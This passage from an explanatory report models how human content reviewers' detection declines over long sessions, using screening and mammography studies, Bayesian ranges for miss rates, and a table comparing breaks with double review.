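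Estimating one person's curve takes longer. Screeners in the longer sessions of the airport study saw an average of 287 test images each over four months. Even if half of those came early and half late, they would be too few to reliably detect a ten-point fall in one person.

The same test items can show whether a second reviewer is worthwhile, if the team sends that reviewer the items the first one missed, mixed in with ordinary entries. If the first reviewer misses 40 of 200 test items, an estimate of c near 40 percent has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. That is too wide to distinguish 38 percent from 50 percent, so a team would need several months of results before relying on c to choose between breaks and double review.

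#### Carrying the uncertainty through

A miss rate based on a few test items should enter the estimate as a range. Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026), in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, show how to do this with Bayesian inference, which starts from a range of plausible error rates and narrows it as results arrive. They record each result as a number of errors in a number of trials, which suits test items well.

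If a team starts by treating every miss rate as equally likely, and reviewers then miss 5 of 25 test items late in a shift, the true miss rate has a 90 percent chance of being between 11 and 36 percent. With 20 misses in 100, the range narrows to between 14 and 27 percent. In three examples using synthetic data modelled on the database behind IDHEAS-ECA, Radziszewski and Sakurahara found ranges whose top was between 1.9 and 3.6 times the bottom. They expect the top to be five to ten times the bottom where data are very sparse. A team can compare schedules at both ends of such a range to see whether its choice of schedule holds at both.

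### Which decisions depend on the size of the decline?

A team that has not measured its own decline can run the estimate for several possible declines. In the table, every reviewer starts by missing 10 percent of harmful entries, τ is 20 minutes, and breaks fully restore detection.

A case with no decline is realistic for short sessions. NIHR's *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time*, a summary from the UK's public funder of health research, reports that English readers' cancer detection held steady over about 40 mammograms. The field-sized decline of three points is between the results for airport screening at an average pace and for Norwegian mammography. The laboratory-sized decline of ten points is Teichner's average.

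| | No decline | Field-sized (3 points) | Laboratory-sized (10 points) | Worked example (15 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses in 120-minute sessions | 10.0% | 12.5% | 18.3% | 22.5% |
| Misses in 20-minute sessions | 10.0% | 11.1% | 13.7% | 15.5% |
| Misses in 120-minute sessions, half of entries reviewed twice, with c at 50% | 7.5% | 9.4% | 13.8% | 16.9% |
| Double review beats breaks if c is below | 100% | 78% | 49% | 38% |

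The best use of extra staff depends on the size of the decline. With no decline, or one of the size seen in the field, adding a second reviewer who catches half of what the first missed is clearly better than 20-minute sessions. With a decline of the size seen in the laboratory, the two are almost equal, and with the 15-point decline, the 20-minute sessions are better.

The value of the breaks depends even more on the size of the decline. Shortening sessions from two hours to 20 minutes catches 14 more of every 1,000 harmful entries if the decline is the size found in the field, and 47 more if it is the size found in the laboratory. Whether catching 14 more justifies 50 percent more staff depends on how much harm each entry does. Short pauses are easier to justify because they cost far less, and so are breaks that reviewers spend on other work that has to be done anyway.

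Some decisions are the same in every column. Breaks that nobody covers are a bad idea when the queue is full, since they would raise misses from 12.5 to 41 percent even with a field-sized decline. Raising the starting hit rate through clearer policies or better displays helps whatever the decline. An increase of five points throughout the session would catch 50 more of every 1,000 harmful entries, which is more than switching to 20-minute sessions would catch with either a field-sized or a laboratory-sized decline.

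A very busy queue may need a different curve. In Meuter and Lacherez's busy airport sessions, the decline sped up after 20 minutes, which an exponential curve can't represent. A team whose reviewers work at that pace should use the measured hit rate for each ten-minute block and should not run sessions longer than those it has tested.
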